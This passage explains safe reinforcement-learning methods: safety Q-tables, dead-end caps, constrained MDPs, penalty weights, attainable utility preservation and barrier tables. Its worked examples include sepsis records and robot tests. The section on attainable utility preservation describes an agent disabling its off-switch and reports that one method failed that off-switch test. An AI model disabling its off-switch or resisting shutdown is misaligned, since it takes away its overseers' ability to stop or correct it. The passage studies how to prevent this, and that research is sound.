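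The agent can't apply this condition directly, because it doesn't know which states are dead ends. The minimum-cost safety table provides the missing information. If costs are undiscounted, each entry is the sum of three probabilities:

Q_safe(s,a) = F + P + M

F is the probability that the action causes harm immediately, and P is the probability that it leads to a dead end. M is the probability that the next state leaves some chance of avoiding harm, but harm follows even though the agent makes the safest choices from then on. The sum follows from the Bellman equation, because immediate harm and dead ends contribute their full probability, while any other next state contributes its probability times the lowest risk achievable from there.

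The cap is then

π(a | s) ≤ 1 − Q_safe(s,a)

M can't be negative, so the cap, 1 − Q_safe(s,a), is at most 1 − (F + P). If F + P is at least λ, the cap is at most 1 − λ, as the condition requires. The same cap satisfies the condition for every λ. Fatemi and colleagues write the cap as 1 + Q_D(s,a) because their table records harm as −1, which makes −Q_D(s,a) the lowest achievable probability of a bad outcome.

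In the 80 per cent example, if M is 0, the entry is 0.8 and the cap is 0.2. If bad luck adds another 10 per cent, the entry is 0.9 and the cap is 0.1, which is stricter than the condition requires.

The cap is much less effective against small risks. An action with a 5 per cent chance of harm can have a probability of up to 0.95. If the agent chooses between that action and a harmless one at each of 20 steps, its total risk can still reach 0.62, compared with 0.64 if it took the risky action every time. The cap is also a poor fit for an agent that always takes the action it ranks highest, since it allows a probability of 1 only when the predicted cost is 0. It is better suited to exploration, where the agent already chooses at random.

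*Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri, 2020), a patent application from the same research, defines a secure random walk for exploring under the cap. The walk chooses each action with a probability proportional to that action's cap.

| Action | Q_safe | Cap | Probability in the secure random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean over the edge | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
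| Walk forward | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Step back | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The caps add up to 2, so each probability is half its cap. If the agent makes the safest choices afterwards, its risk is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.16, compared with 0.33 if it chose the three actions equally often. All entries in the safety table start at 0, so the agent at first tries every action equally often and avoids an action only as evidence of harm builds up.

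The agent uses this walk only when it explores, and otherwise takes the action with the highest task value. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri prove that Q-learning still finds the best task values, provided the agent keeps visiting every state that is not a dead end. Their definition of a dead end also rules out any later reward, so the agent loses no reward by avoiding one.

### When the caps cannot all hold

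The probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, which is impossible if their caps add up to less. Suppose there are only two actions, and each leads to a dead end 60 per cent of the time. Each has a cap of 0.4, so their probabilities can add up to at most 0.8.

The secure random walk divides each cap by their total, 0.8, and gives both actions a probability of 0.5, which is above the cap of 0.4. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri say that the walk guarantees security, but no policy can provide it in this state. In a dead end, every cap is 0, and their rule chooses all actions equally often.

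With n actions, the caps can all hold only if the predicted costs add up to at most n − 1. One harmless action is always enough, because its cap is 1 and it can take all the probability the others leave.

Adding more actions makes the caps easier to satisfy without making the agent safer. If ten actions each have an 80 per cent risk, their caps add up to 2, so the agent can stay within all of them. Its risk is still 80 per cent whatever it chooses. Splitting one action into several has a similar effect. If a designer replaces "steer left" with two nearly identical angles, each with a cap of 0.2, the agent can steer left 40 per cent of the time instead of 20.

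### Tests in games

In 2019, Fatemi and colleagues compared the secure random walk with standard exploration methods in two sets of experiments, one of them on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Their 2021 paper illustrates the tables with a small grid called Life-Gate, where the agent tries to reach a "life gate" and avoid "death gates". Part of the grid is a region of dead ends, where the agent can keep choosing actions for a random number of steps but always eventually reaches a death gate.

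The agent learned two tables with ordinary Q-learning. One recorded −1 for reaching a death gate, and the other recorded +1 for reaching the life gate. When training was about 90 per cent complete, thresholds of −0.7 on the first table and 0.7 on the second separated the dead ends from most other squares, with a few errors. The penalty was undiscounted, so the number of steps from a dead end to a death gate did not affect the dead end's value.

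The second table estimates the highest achievable probability of a good outcome after each action. Fatemi and colleagues derive a matching floor from it. An agent that takes each action with at least this probability will choose promising actions often enough. But the floors can conflict, as the caps can. If two actions both make a good outcome achievable with certainty, each has a floor of 1, and the agent cannot meet both. In practice, the researchers used the second table only to confirm warnings from the first.

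### Dead ends in intensive care

Fatemi and colleagues then looked for dead ends in the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The records came from MIMIC-III, a public database, and 1,881 of the patients died. The researchers divided each stay into four-hour steps and defined 25 treatment options by combining five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. One neural network summarised the patient's history as a state. Two others replaced the Life-Gate tables, with death and discharge as the outcomes.

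The patients' doctors had already chosen every treatment, so the researchers used the networks to raise warnings instead of applying the cap. They red-flagged a treatment if its estimated lowest risk of death was above 25 per cent and its estimated chance of recovery was below 75 per cent. To flag a patient's state, they used the median estimate across all 25 treatments, because the best estimate was more likely to be wrong.

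Among the patients who died, the networks flagged more than 12 per cent of treatments as harmful 24 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.6 per cent. They also identified 2.7 per cent of these patients as in a dead end up to 48 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.2 per cent. A red flag persisted throughout the last eight hours for 13.9 per cent of the patients who died, while 0.5 per cent of survivors had flags lasting longer than eight hours.

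The researchers also compared 74 patients who died with 77 who survived and aligned their records at the first flag. Both groups had similar value estimates and severity scores beforehand. The estimates began to fall sharply 4 to 8 hours before the flag, then recovered for the survivors and collapsed for those who died. The treatments patients received also had clearly worse estimates than the five safest of the 25 options.

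This suggests that some patients might have done better with different treatment, but the records can't prove it. The 12 per cent refers to treatments that the networks flagged, and nobody observed how the same patient would have done on a different dose. Doctors also treat deteriorating patients more aggressively. Doses of fluid and vasopressors rose steeply just as the estimates fell, so a high dose could look dangerous because doctors gave it to patients who were already getting worse. The similar severity scores make this explanation less likely, but doctors may have noticed signs that the scores left out.

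The outcome is also ambiguous. The researchers counted the last recorded point of a fatal stay as death, even when a patient had asked for treatment to stop or staff had disconnected life support. Some apparent dead ends may therefore reflect a decision to end treatment. The researchers chose a red-flag threshold of 25 per cent because it gave the fewest errors on their data, but this is far from the certainty that defines a dead end.

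Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that the networks were probably extrapolating to treatments with little data. They had not tested the method on another hospital's records or asked clinicians to review its warnings. They advise doctors to use the warnings as a prompt for closer attention, never as the sole reason to withhold treatment.

*Systematic Rectification of Language Models via Dead-end Analysis* applies the same idea to toxic text. A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. The method makes each possible next token less likely in proportion to the probability that the finished text will be toxic if that token is chosen. Filters that remove forbidden words don't account for what comes later, so they let through a harmless word that is likely to begin a toxic sentence.

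### Giving more weight to whichever objective is doing worse

A fixed β gives each unit of predicted cost the same weight, whether the action is nearly safe or very dangerous. In *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) make the weight depend on how well each objective is being met. Their method gives the most weight to the worst-served objective but still counts the others, whereas a strict maximin rule uses only the worst-served one.

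They pass each value through a curve and add the results. The curve they found most promising is

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

The agent applies it when choosing an action, so the tables stay unchanged. With a safety table of costs, the score is

f(Q_task(s,a)) + f(−Q_safe(s,a))

The logarithm makes each further gain in task value count less, and the exponential makes each further increase in predicted cost count more. Raising the task value from 0 to 10 adds 2.4 to the score, but raising it from 10 to 20 adds only 0.65. Raising the predicted cost from 0 to 1 subtracts 1.7, but raising it from 4 to 5 subtracts 94. At a task value of 10 and a predicted cost of 1, a small decrease in predicted cost raises the score about 30 times as much as an equal increase in task value.

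However, safety has no built-in priority. If the task value is −3 and the predicted cost is 1, task performance is worse than safety, so a small improvement in the task value counts about seven times as much as an equal improvement in safety.

The curve also makes the choice sensitive to units. If costs are probabilities, they never exceed 1, and the curve is almost straight for small values, so a predicted cost of 0.1 subtracts 0.105. On the journey, the agent would then take the short route, which scores 2.29 against 1.95 for the long one. If the designer counts each harmful event as 5 instead of 1, the short route scores 1.75 and the agent takes the long one. Smith and colleagues' method includes a scaling factor for each objective, but they left it at 1 in their tests.

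Under the curve, adding the same reward to both routes can change which one the agent chooses. Suppose each route brings an extra 100 units of reward, while the short route still has a predicted cost of 0.1. The short route's advantage in task value shrinks from 0.45 to 0.04, which no longer makes up for its risk, so the agent switches to the long route. Under Nana's rule or a veto, the extra reward doesn't affect the choice.

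This curve beat the thresholded safety rule on BreakableBottles but did badly in Sokoban. Later tests by the same researchers suggested why it learned faster on BreakableBottles. An agent with a threshold mostly ignores the task until its predicted safety is good enough, whereas the curve always gives some weight to both the task and safety. When they rounded the values before applying the curve, so that it rose in steps, performance on BreakableBottles fell as the steps got larger. But the Sokoban result shows that always trading task performance against safety can also lead an agent to accept a side effect that a threshold would have ruled out.

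Another version of the rule keeps the task value as it is and subtracts the square of the predicted cost. Squaring makes large costs matter more, but it shrinks any cost below 1, so a probability of 0.1 would subtract only 0.01. The rule also assumes that the safety signal is never positive. In the low-impact grids, however, an agent that repairs its damage receives a positive signal, which squaring turns into a loss. In the later tests, this version did worse than simply adding the two values.

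The agent applies these curves to the values in its tables, which are average outcomes. A 1 per cent chance of a penalty of 10 has an expected penalty of 0.1, so the exponential subtracts 0.105, the same as for a certain penalty of 0.1. If the agent applied the exponential to each possible outcome before averaging, it would subtract about 220 for the same action.

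## How separate tables differ from a penalty in the reward

A simpler way to discourage harm is to subtract the cost from the reward, so that the agent learns from the single number r − λc. The designer fixes the penalty weight λ before training. The agent then keeps one table and applies ordinary Q-learning to this penalised reward:

Q_λ(s,a) ← Q_λ(s,a) + α [ r − λc + γ max_b Q_λ(s′,b) − Q_λ(s,a) ]

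On the journey with a short and a long route, the short route is worth 10 − 0.1λ and the long route 6, so the agent takes the long route only when λ exceeds 40. If both rewards double, the values become 20 − 0.1λ and 12, and λ must exceed 80. An agent with λ = 50 therefore switches from the long route to the short one. With separate tables, doubling the rewards doubles the entries in the task table but leaves the short route's predicted harm at 0.1, so a veto with a threshold of 0.05 still blocks that route.

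With separate tables, the designer chooses a threshold for how probable harm may be, rather than a λ for how much reward would make up for one harmful event. The designer also cannot read the risk from a penalised table. With λ = 50, for example, the entry for the short route is 5, the same as for a harmless trip with a reward of 5. The agent has to relearn the penalised table whenever the designer changes λ, because λ is part of the update.

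### What a penalty does better

A single table evaluates reward and cost under the same later policy, so it avoids the mismatch between two separately optimised tables. In the earlier example, the agent took action a in order to take action x later, but the veto then blocked x. With λ = 20, the penalised table holds −10 for x, 0 for y, 0 for a and 4 for b, so the agent correctly takes b without a masked update.

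A penalty also makes the convergence theory simpler. If the reward r and cost c are bounded, r − λc is also a bounded reward, so Watkins and Dayan's proof applies under its usual conditions. No mask has to settle before the task values can converge. A penalty doesn't remove any actions, so the agent needs no fallback. The penalty also accounts for small differences in risk, which a veto ignores below its threshold.

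### How large the penalty must be to rule out harm

If the designer tolerates no harm, a large enough penalty can have the same effect as a veto. Suppose the numbers of states and actions are finite, runs start in a fixed state, and some policy is harmless. Then there are finitely many deterministic policies, and each harmful one has an expected cost above 0, so the designer can choose a λ that makes every harmful policy worse than the best harmless one. On the journey, the short route brings 4 extra units of reward and a 0.1 probability of harm, so λ must exceed 4 / 0.1 = 40. If the probability were 0.001, λ would have to exceed 4,000. To choose λ, the designer therefore needs to know how small the risks can be.

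Discounting makes this harder, because it shrinks the penalty for distant harm along with distant reward. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculate a penalty that is large enough despite discounting. They model harm as a state that the agent can never leave, where it receives −C at every step. Their proof assumes that outcomes are deterministic, that all rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and that the agent reaches harm within H steps of entering any dead end.

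An unsafe action can then earn at most r_max for H steps, followed by −C for ever. With a discount factor γ below 1, this adds up to

[ r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H ] / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe for ever and earn at least r_min / (1 − γ). The safe action is therefore always better if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.95 and harm arriving within H = 50 steps, the per-step penalty C must exceed about 12. Losing 12 at every step for ever is equivalent to a single penalty of 240, while the agent can earn at most 20 from the task. If harm always arrives within 10 steps, C only has to exceed 0.67, which is equivalent to a single penalty of about 13. The same factor γ^H appeared in Zhang and colleagues' threshold for a veto, which had to be low enough to catch distant harm.

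In practice, Thomas and colleagues learn a model of the environment, simulate up to ten steps ahead and recalculate the penalty C from the rewards seen so far. They tested the method on four simulated robots that had to move forward without falling or hitting their heads. It earned at least as much reward as Recovery RL and three other safe-learning methods, with a fraction of the violations. The other methods did not use a learned model, so this comparison doesn't show that a penalty is better than a safety critic. The same algorithm with C = 0 had more violations, which is better evidence that the penalty helped. Larger fixed values of C reduced violations further, but the robots learned the task more slowly.

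The researchers also outline a bound for random outcomes but did not test it. The agent should prefer any action whose lowest achievable risk is below p to any action whose risk is p or more. They assume that after a riskier action, harm arrives within H steps with probability at least q. The bound works only if qγ^H is greater than p. But they also state that q is at most p, so the condition never holds, because γ^H is below 1.

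Timing is the difficulty, because discounting can make a 4.9 per cent risk of immediate harm count for more than a 5.1 per cent risk of harm 50 steps later, however large the penalty. The bound can apply only if the risks are widely separated, for example if every action's risk is either below 5 per cent or above 90 per cent.

### When some harm is acceptable on average

The two methods produce policies that differ from the best policy in a constrained MDP when the limit on average harm is above 0. The table shows the results for the journey with a limit of 0.05.

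| Rule | Expected reward | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Penalised reward, λ below 40 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Penalised reward, λ above 40 | 6 | 0 |
| Veto at 0.05 | 6 | 0 |
| Each route half the time | 8 | 0.05 |

At λ = 40, both routes and every mixture of them have a penalised value of 6. The best policy, the even mixture, therefore ties with taking the short route every time. An agent that picks the highest entry in its table has no basis for choosing the even mixture.

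This value of λ is the problem's Lagrange multiplier, the price of harm at which the penalised problem has the same best value as the constrained one. To compare them, the designer adds back the price of the harm that the limit allows:

max over π of [ J(π) − 40(J_c(π) − 0.05) ] = 6 + 40 × 0.05 = 8

The right multiplier λ gives the optimal value of the constrained problem but does not identify an optimal policy. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that it does. For a fixed λ, the penalised problem is an ordinary MDP, so at least one of its optimal policies is deterministic. If no deterministic policy is optimal for the constrained problem, solving the penalised problem can give a policy that is not optimal for the constrained one.

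He illustrates this with two states, left and right, and a discount factor of 0, so that only the first step counts. An agent that starts on the left can stay for no reward or move right for a reward of 1. An agent that starts on the right can only stay, for a reward of 1. A second signal is −1 for moving right, 0 for staying on the left and +1 for staying on the right. The average of this signal must be at least 0.

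The best choice on the left depends on how often runs start somewhere else. If three-quarters of runs start on the left, the best policy moves right in a third of those runs. The average of the second signal is then 0.75 × (−1/3) + 0.25 = 0, and the expected reward is 0.5, compared with 0.25 for always staying. If 60 per cent of runs start on the left, the best policy moves right in two-thirds of those runs, and if all runs start there, it never moves.

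A veto doesn't solve this problem either, because it always allows the move or always blocks it, whatever the run. It can be too strict, as on the journey, or too lax, as on the 20-section ramp.

Some designers may refuse to let an agent choose actions at random. Szepesvári notes that random choices are hard to justify in applications such as autonomous driving, where people want an explanation for each decision. But restricting the agent to deterministic policies can make the problem much harder to solve. With one limit, it is easy to check whether any policy meets it by finding the minimum-cost policy. With two or more, checking whether any deterministic policy meets them all is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case.

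The proof turns a route-finding puzzle into a constrained MDP. The agent moves along the links of a network with N points and earns a reward of 1 each time it leaves the starting point. A tour that visits every point once before returning has a discounted value of 1/(1 − γ^N). An upper and a lower limit can together require exactly this value. A deterministic policy that meets both limits exists only if the network has such a tour, and finding one is a well-known hard problem.

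### Adjusting the weight during learning

Instead of fixing λ, the agent can raise it when harm exceeds the limit and lower it when there is room to spare:

λ ← max(0, λ + k[ J_c(π) − d ])

Here k is a step size. On the journey, the agent takes the short route while λ is below 40. That route's harm of 0.1 is above the limit of 0.05, so λ rises. Once λ passes 40, the agent switches to the long route, harm drops to 0 and λ falls again. Over many runs, the agent uses each route about half the time, so its average reward is close to 8. But at any given moment, its policy always picks the same route.

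Szepesvári argues that this oscillation is unavoidable if the policy adapts quickly and the weight slowly, as in most published methods that use two speeds. He recommends having the weight adapt faster than the policy. In a simulated problem with one state and two actions, the policy settled on the correct mixture only when the weight changed faster, and even then it converged slowly. He had not seen a complete proof that the approach works in general. The approach also needs a policy that can change gradually, which rules out an agent that always takes the action with the highest value in a table.

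Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, combine an adjustable weight with separate tables. Their algorithm, Triple-Q, keeps one Q-table for reward, one for the constraint and a number Z called a virtual queue. Written in terms of cost, the agent takes the action with the highest value of

Q_task(s,a) − (Z/η) Q_safe(s,a)

where η is a constant. This looks like Nana's rule, but the algorithm sets the weight itself. It divides training into blocks of episodes and updates Z after each block:

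Z ← max(0, Z + average predicted cost − d + ε)

The small margin ε makes the agent slightly more cautious than the limit requires. Both tables use an update like Sarsa's, so their estimates assume the same later behaviour, which avoids the mismatch that Russell and Zimdars found. The algorithm resets its learning rates at the start of each block so that the tables can adjust when Z changes.

Wei and colleagues prove that the total reward lost relative to the best constrained policy grows at most in proportion to K^0.8, apart from logarithmic factors, where K is the number of episodes. The resulting bound on the average loss per episode shrinks in proportion to K^−0.2, so halving it takes 32 times as many episodes. If K is large enough and some policy stays below the limit by some margin, the total constraint violation is zero. The earlier *Model-Free Algorithm and Regret Analysis for MDPs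 with Long-Term Constraints* (2020) also extends Q-learning with Lagrange multipliers, but it guarantees only that the total violation grows more slowly than the number of steps.

Zero violation here means that the total over all episodes is within the limit. A cautious episode can offset a dangerous one, so the result does not guarantee that any particular episode is safe. The theorem's condition on K also requires more than 10⁴⁰ training episodes for the journey, even though it has only one state, three actions and one decision per run. The algorithm may work much sooner, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

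### Safety critics that change the reward

A safety critic can also adjust the reward during training instead of blocking actions. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, train a critic to predict future cost under the current policy and add the cost that the agent has already incurred in the run. If the total x is within the limit d, the ideal rule leaves the reward unchanged. Otherwise, it replaces the reward with a large negative number. They approximate this rule by multiplying the reward by

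f(x) = [ b^d / (b^d − 1) ] × (1 − b^(x−d))

With b = 3 and d = 25, the multiplier is almost 1 at a total cost of 20, 0.67 at 24, 0 at 25 and −2 at 26. The same action can therefore earn its full reward early in a run and a negative reward later. The multiplier responds to predicted harm, unlike a penalty on the present cost.

The rule works only if rewards are positive. Above the limit, a reward of −1 would become +2, so the agent would gain from doing badly at the task. A reward of 0 would stay at 0, however dangerous the action.

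On six Safety Gym tasks, the method kept average costs close to the limit of 25 per episode. It earned more reward than the two other methods that roughly stayed within the limit, one of which used a Lagrange multiplier. Constrained Policy Optimization earned more on some tasks but greatly exceeded the limit. These results average only three training runs.

Zhang and Guo also tested which parts of the method mattered. The multiplier depends on the critic, which depends on the policy, so they included this dependence when calculating policy updates. Leaving it out made learning slower and less stable. Applying the final limit from the start also reduced performance. In the full method, they start with a limit of 50 and lower it to 25 over the first 15 per cent of training, deliberately allowing more harm at first.

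### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation uses extra Q-tables to penalise side effects that the designer has not listed. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary rewards and learn a Q-table for each. The tables don't predict harm. They measure how well the agent could pursue other goals if it wanted to, and the penalty is the amount by which an action changes this ability compared with doing nothing, written ∅:

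Penalty(s,a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅)|

The agent then learns its task from the reward

R(s,a) − λ × Penalty(s,a) / Scale(s)

where Scale(s) is the sum of the auxiliary values for doing nothing. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 5 if the agent does nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner changes their values to 2 and 6. The penalty is 3 + 1 = 4 and the scale is 10, so with λ = 0.67 the agent loses about 0.27 units of reward.

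The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. If it counted only losses, an agent about to be switched off could disable its off-switch without penalty, since staying on would increase its ability to pursue every auxiliary goal.

Turner and colleagues tested the method on small grids where the agent could, for example, trap a crate or bump into a person on the way to its goal. They generated the auxiliary rewards at random, and as few as five were enough to discourage side effects. They take this as evidence that an agent's ability to achieve one goal tends to correlate with its ability to achieve others. However, the agent never finished the task when the penalty weight λ was above 1. Reaching the goal earned 1 but ended the episode, which reduced all the auxiliary values to 0 and made the penalty equal to the scale it is divided by. The net reward for finishing was therefore 1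 − λ.

The model-free version failed the off-switch test because its auxiliary table assumed that if the agent did nothing, it would disable the switch on the next step. The agent had two steps in which to disable the switch. With γ = 0.996 and an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the agent stayed on, disabling the switch at once was worth 250 and doing nothing was worth 249, so the penalty was 1 instead of 250. The researchers address this by using a model to simulate several steps of inaction before comparing the values.

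In his 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner reports that the method scales to complex environments. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) identifies three remaining problems: the agent needs the auxiliary Q-functions, the designer has no principled way to choose λ, and nothing guarantees a limit on violations. Its method accepts other scores in place of Q-values and adjusts λ during use based on observed outcomes. This gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

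### Can a single reward express a safety rule?

The difference between these methods bears on the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's proposal that all goals can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what this requires. They represent a goal as a set of preferences between gambles over possible histories, and prove that a single reward can express it if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

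1. **Completeness:** For any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
2. **Transitivity:** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. **Independence:** If A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than the same coin toss between B and C.
4. **Continuity:** If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
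5. **Temporal γ-indifference:** Putting the same event before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor for that event.

The fifth axiom ensures that the reward can depend on the latest event alone. Bowling and colleagues show that constrained MDPs can violate both independence and continuity, and the journey example illustrates the violation of independence. With a limit of 0.05, the long route is better than the short one because the short one breaks the limit. Mixing each route equally with the long route reverses this preference, which violates independence. The first mixture is still the long route, worth 6, while the second takes each route half the time, meets the limit and is worth 8.

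To see that continuity fails, let A be the even mixture, B the long route and C the short route. A is better than B, and B is better than C. But A uses up the limit, so adding even a tiny chance of C exceeds it and makes the gamble worse than B, so no gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

This counts against average limits if goals ought to satisfy independence, and against the reward hypothesis if they need not. An operator might accept a dangerous trip because the others are safe, but their safety doesn't help the passenger on that trip. Adding the remaining budget to the state, as Tercan and Prabhu do, lets a single reward express a limit on each run. It doesn't work for a limit on the average across runs, because one run isn't enough to tell whether the agent has met it.

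Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single reward can rank all policies in the same order as a rule for combining several rewards only if that rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes lexicographic orderings and rules that first meet a threshold on one objective and then maximise another.

On the journey, a strict ordering ranks waiting above any policy that ever takes the short route. But with λ = 50, the short route scores 5 and waiting scores 0. Raising λ to 200 lowers the short route's score to −10, but an agent that takes it one time in ten and the long route otherwise still scores 4.4. For any λ, a policy that takes the short route rarely enough scores higher than waiting.

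This result depends on requiring the whole order of policies to match. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that for any single deterministic policy whose choices depend only on the current state, some reward makes it optimal. For example, any λ above 40 makes the long route optimal. They want the whole order to match because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank imperfect ones correctly.

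In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) keep the independence axiom but drop continuity. They add an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of a particular unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than any gamble without it. Representing the resulting preferences requires two numbers, which the agent compares lexicographically. The first is the probability of safety minus 1, and the second is the task value, counting reward only from runs that end safely. On the short route, the second number is 0.9 × 10 = 9, whereas an ordinary task table holds 10.

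When every objective has a discount factor below 1, a lexicographic problem provably has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. Ordinary MDPs also have such a policy, but constrained MDPs may not. The agent can therefore find its best action in a lexicographic problem by comparing entries in the current state's row, without knowing where runs start or choosing at random. The proof does not directly cover Safety First, where the probability of safety has a discount factor of exactly 1 until the run ends.

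Shakerinava and colleagues recommend lexicographic goals only where the designer would never trade one objective for the other. They think such cases may be uncommon in practice. They also accept that a single reward may be enough for a specific task in a known, fixed environment. The journey is a task of this kind, but a penalty weight chosen for it may fail on a new road that offers more reward for the same risk.

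## How much harmful experience a safety table needs

A safety table whose entries all start at 0 contains no warnings until harm occurs. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) point out in *Safe-Support Q-Learning* that even safety critics need unsafe transitions in their training data to estimate risk. An action that causes harm one time in 100 takes 100 tries on average to cause harm for the first time, and until then its entry is the same as a harmless action's.

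### Why a mistaken veto can last

An entry that is too low rises as the agent keeps taking the action and causing harm, but an entry that is too high stays too high because the veto stops the agent from trying the action.

Suppose an action has a 2 per cent probability of immediate harm and the threshold is 5 per cent, so the veto should allow it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first harmful outcome raises the entry by almost 0.1, and the veto blocks the action permanently. An agent that keeps taking the action will eventually reach this point.

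Averaging all the outcomes so far is more reliable but doesn't solve the problem. One harmful outcome in the first 19 tries is enough to push the average above 0.05, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁹, or about 0.32. The agent therefore permanently stops using about a third of such actions within their first 19 tries.

Brorholt and colleagues avoid this by letting the agent explore vetoed actions, which causes more harm. A designer can also require more evidence before blocking an action, or tolerate no risk, in which case one harmful outcome is enough to block it.

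### The barrier table

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, take the zero-tolerance approach. Their barrier table B(s,a) records only whether harm is still avoidable with certainty, not how probable it is. An entry of 0 means that after taking a in s, the agent can follow some policy that never causes harm. An entry of −∞ means that every policy carries some risk from there, however small. All entries start at 0, and the agent updates one after each step:

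B(s,a) ← B(s,a) + log(1 − c) + max_b B(s′,b)

The cost c is 1 if the step caused harm and 0 otherwise. Since log 1 is 0 and log 0 counts as −∞, the entry falls to −∞ if the step caused harm or if every action in the next state already has an entry of −∞. Otherwise it stays the same. The update has no learning rate because it doesn't average anything.

Suppose every action on a narrow ledge carries a 10 per cent risk of falling. Once each action has led to a fall, all the entries for the ledge are −∞. The next time a step takes the agent onto the ledge, the entry for that step also becomes −∞, even if the agent doesn't fall on that trip. If the step leads there only in a strong wind, its entry still becomes −∞ after one windy trip.

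One harmful event is enough to mark an action as unsafe in the safety table, because an action with no risk can never cause harm. Later harmless outcomes can't change this conclusion, so the agent never needs to try the action again. But the cost signal must be reliable, since a single false alarm from a collision sensor also blocks an action permanently.

### Separating safety from reward

Castellano and colleagues prove that the agent can learn the barrier without any information about the reward. They define a combined value Q_total, which is the expected discounted reward plus the expected sum of the terms log(1 − c). If rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, then for every policy π

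Q_total^π(s,a) = Q_task^π(s,a) + B^π(s,a)

The proof has two cases. If the policy never causes harm after a, every barrier term is 0 and both sides equal the ordinary task value. If it causes harm with any positive probability, the barrier's expected value is −∞. The task value is finite, so both sides are −∞.

The barrier works like an infinite penalty, so the designer doesn't have to calculate how large λ must be to outweigh the reward. An agent can also learn the barrier once and reuse it for several tasks in the same environment.

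The agent can learn both tables together. After each task update, it adds the barrier entry to the task entry. This sets the task value of an unsafe action to −∞, which has the same effect as a masked update. Castellano and colleagues prove that the task table converges under the usual conditions on rewards and learning rates.

### A bound on the number of samples

Their main bound concerns an agent that can try any action in any state, as in a simulator. At each step it picks at random from the pairs of state and action that it has not yet marked unsafe. If T is the number of samples it takes to find every unsafe pair, then

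E[T] ≤ (L + 1) × |S||A| / ρ × log(|S||A| + 1)

Here |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions, so |S||A| is the number of entries in the table. L is the lag, the most steps the agent may have to wait for the harm from an unsafe action to appear. Every non-zero transition probability is at least ρ, and the proof assumes the same of every non-zero probability of immediate harm. The logarithm is natural.

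With 100 states, 4 actions, L = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the table has 400 entries and the bound is

3 × 400 / 0.1 × log 401 ≈ 72,000

The next table shows how the bound changes when one of these numbers changes.

| Change | Bound on expected samples |
|---|---|
| None | 72,000 |
| 200 states instead of 100 | 160,000 |
| L = 20 instead of 2 | 500,000 |
| ρ = 0.01 instead of 0.1 | 720,000 |
| ρ = 0.001 instead of 0.1 | 7.2 million |

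Learning about rare events takes many samples because the agent has to wait for them to occur. The last unsafe pairs also take the longest to find. If only one remains among 400 candidates, the agent picks it once in 400 samples on average. With ρ = 0.1, it may need to pick that pair ten times before the harmful event occurs, which would take about 4,000 samples.

Castellano and colleagues call the bound loose. It also limits the expected number of times the agent takes an unsafe action, whether or not harm follows. The number of harmful events is much smaller. Each one marks a new state-action pair as unsafe, and the agent never samples that pair again, so a 400-entry table allows at most 400 harmful events.

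A robot in the real world can't jump to an arbitrary state, so it may take much longer to find the dangers. It also can't tell when it has found them all, because ρ and L are unknown and an entry of 0 can mean that an action is either safe or untested. An action that causes harm 1 per cent of the time still has about a 5 per cent chance of causing none in 300 tries, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

### Why finding dangers can be cheaper than finding the best policy

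One harmful event is enough to mark an action as unsafe, but estimating an average reward takes many samples. Castellano and colleagues compare their bound with a known one for finding a policy within ε of the best. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the two bounds grow in proportion to

(L + 1)|S||A| / ρ and |S||A| / [(1 − γ)³ε²]

With L = 2, ρ = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the safety table needs about 30 samples per entry and the task table about 100 million. This advantage disappears if the dangers are rare enough. In this example, the two sample counts are equal when ρ is about 3 in 100 million.

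The researchers tested the barrier on a simulated robot that moved at constant speed around a square room with an obstacle in the middle. They divided its position and heading into 3,528 states and gave it 8 steering actions. The robot first learned the barrier over two million episodes, starting from random positions, and then learned to reach a goal using only actions the barrier allowed. It reached the goal in all 100 trials at every stage of task training they tested. An ordinary Q-learning agent, which lost 100 points for a collision, succeeded in 49 of 100 trials after 20,000 episodes and did no better after 50,000.

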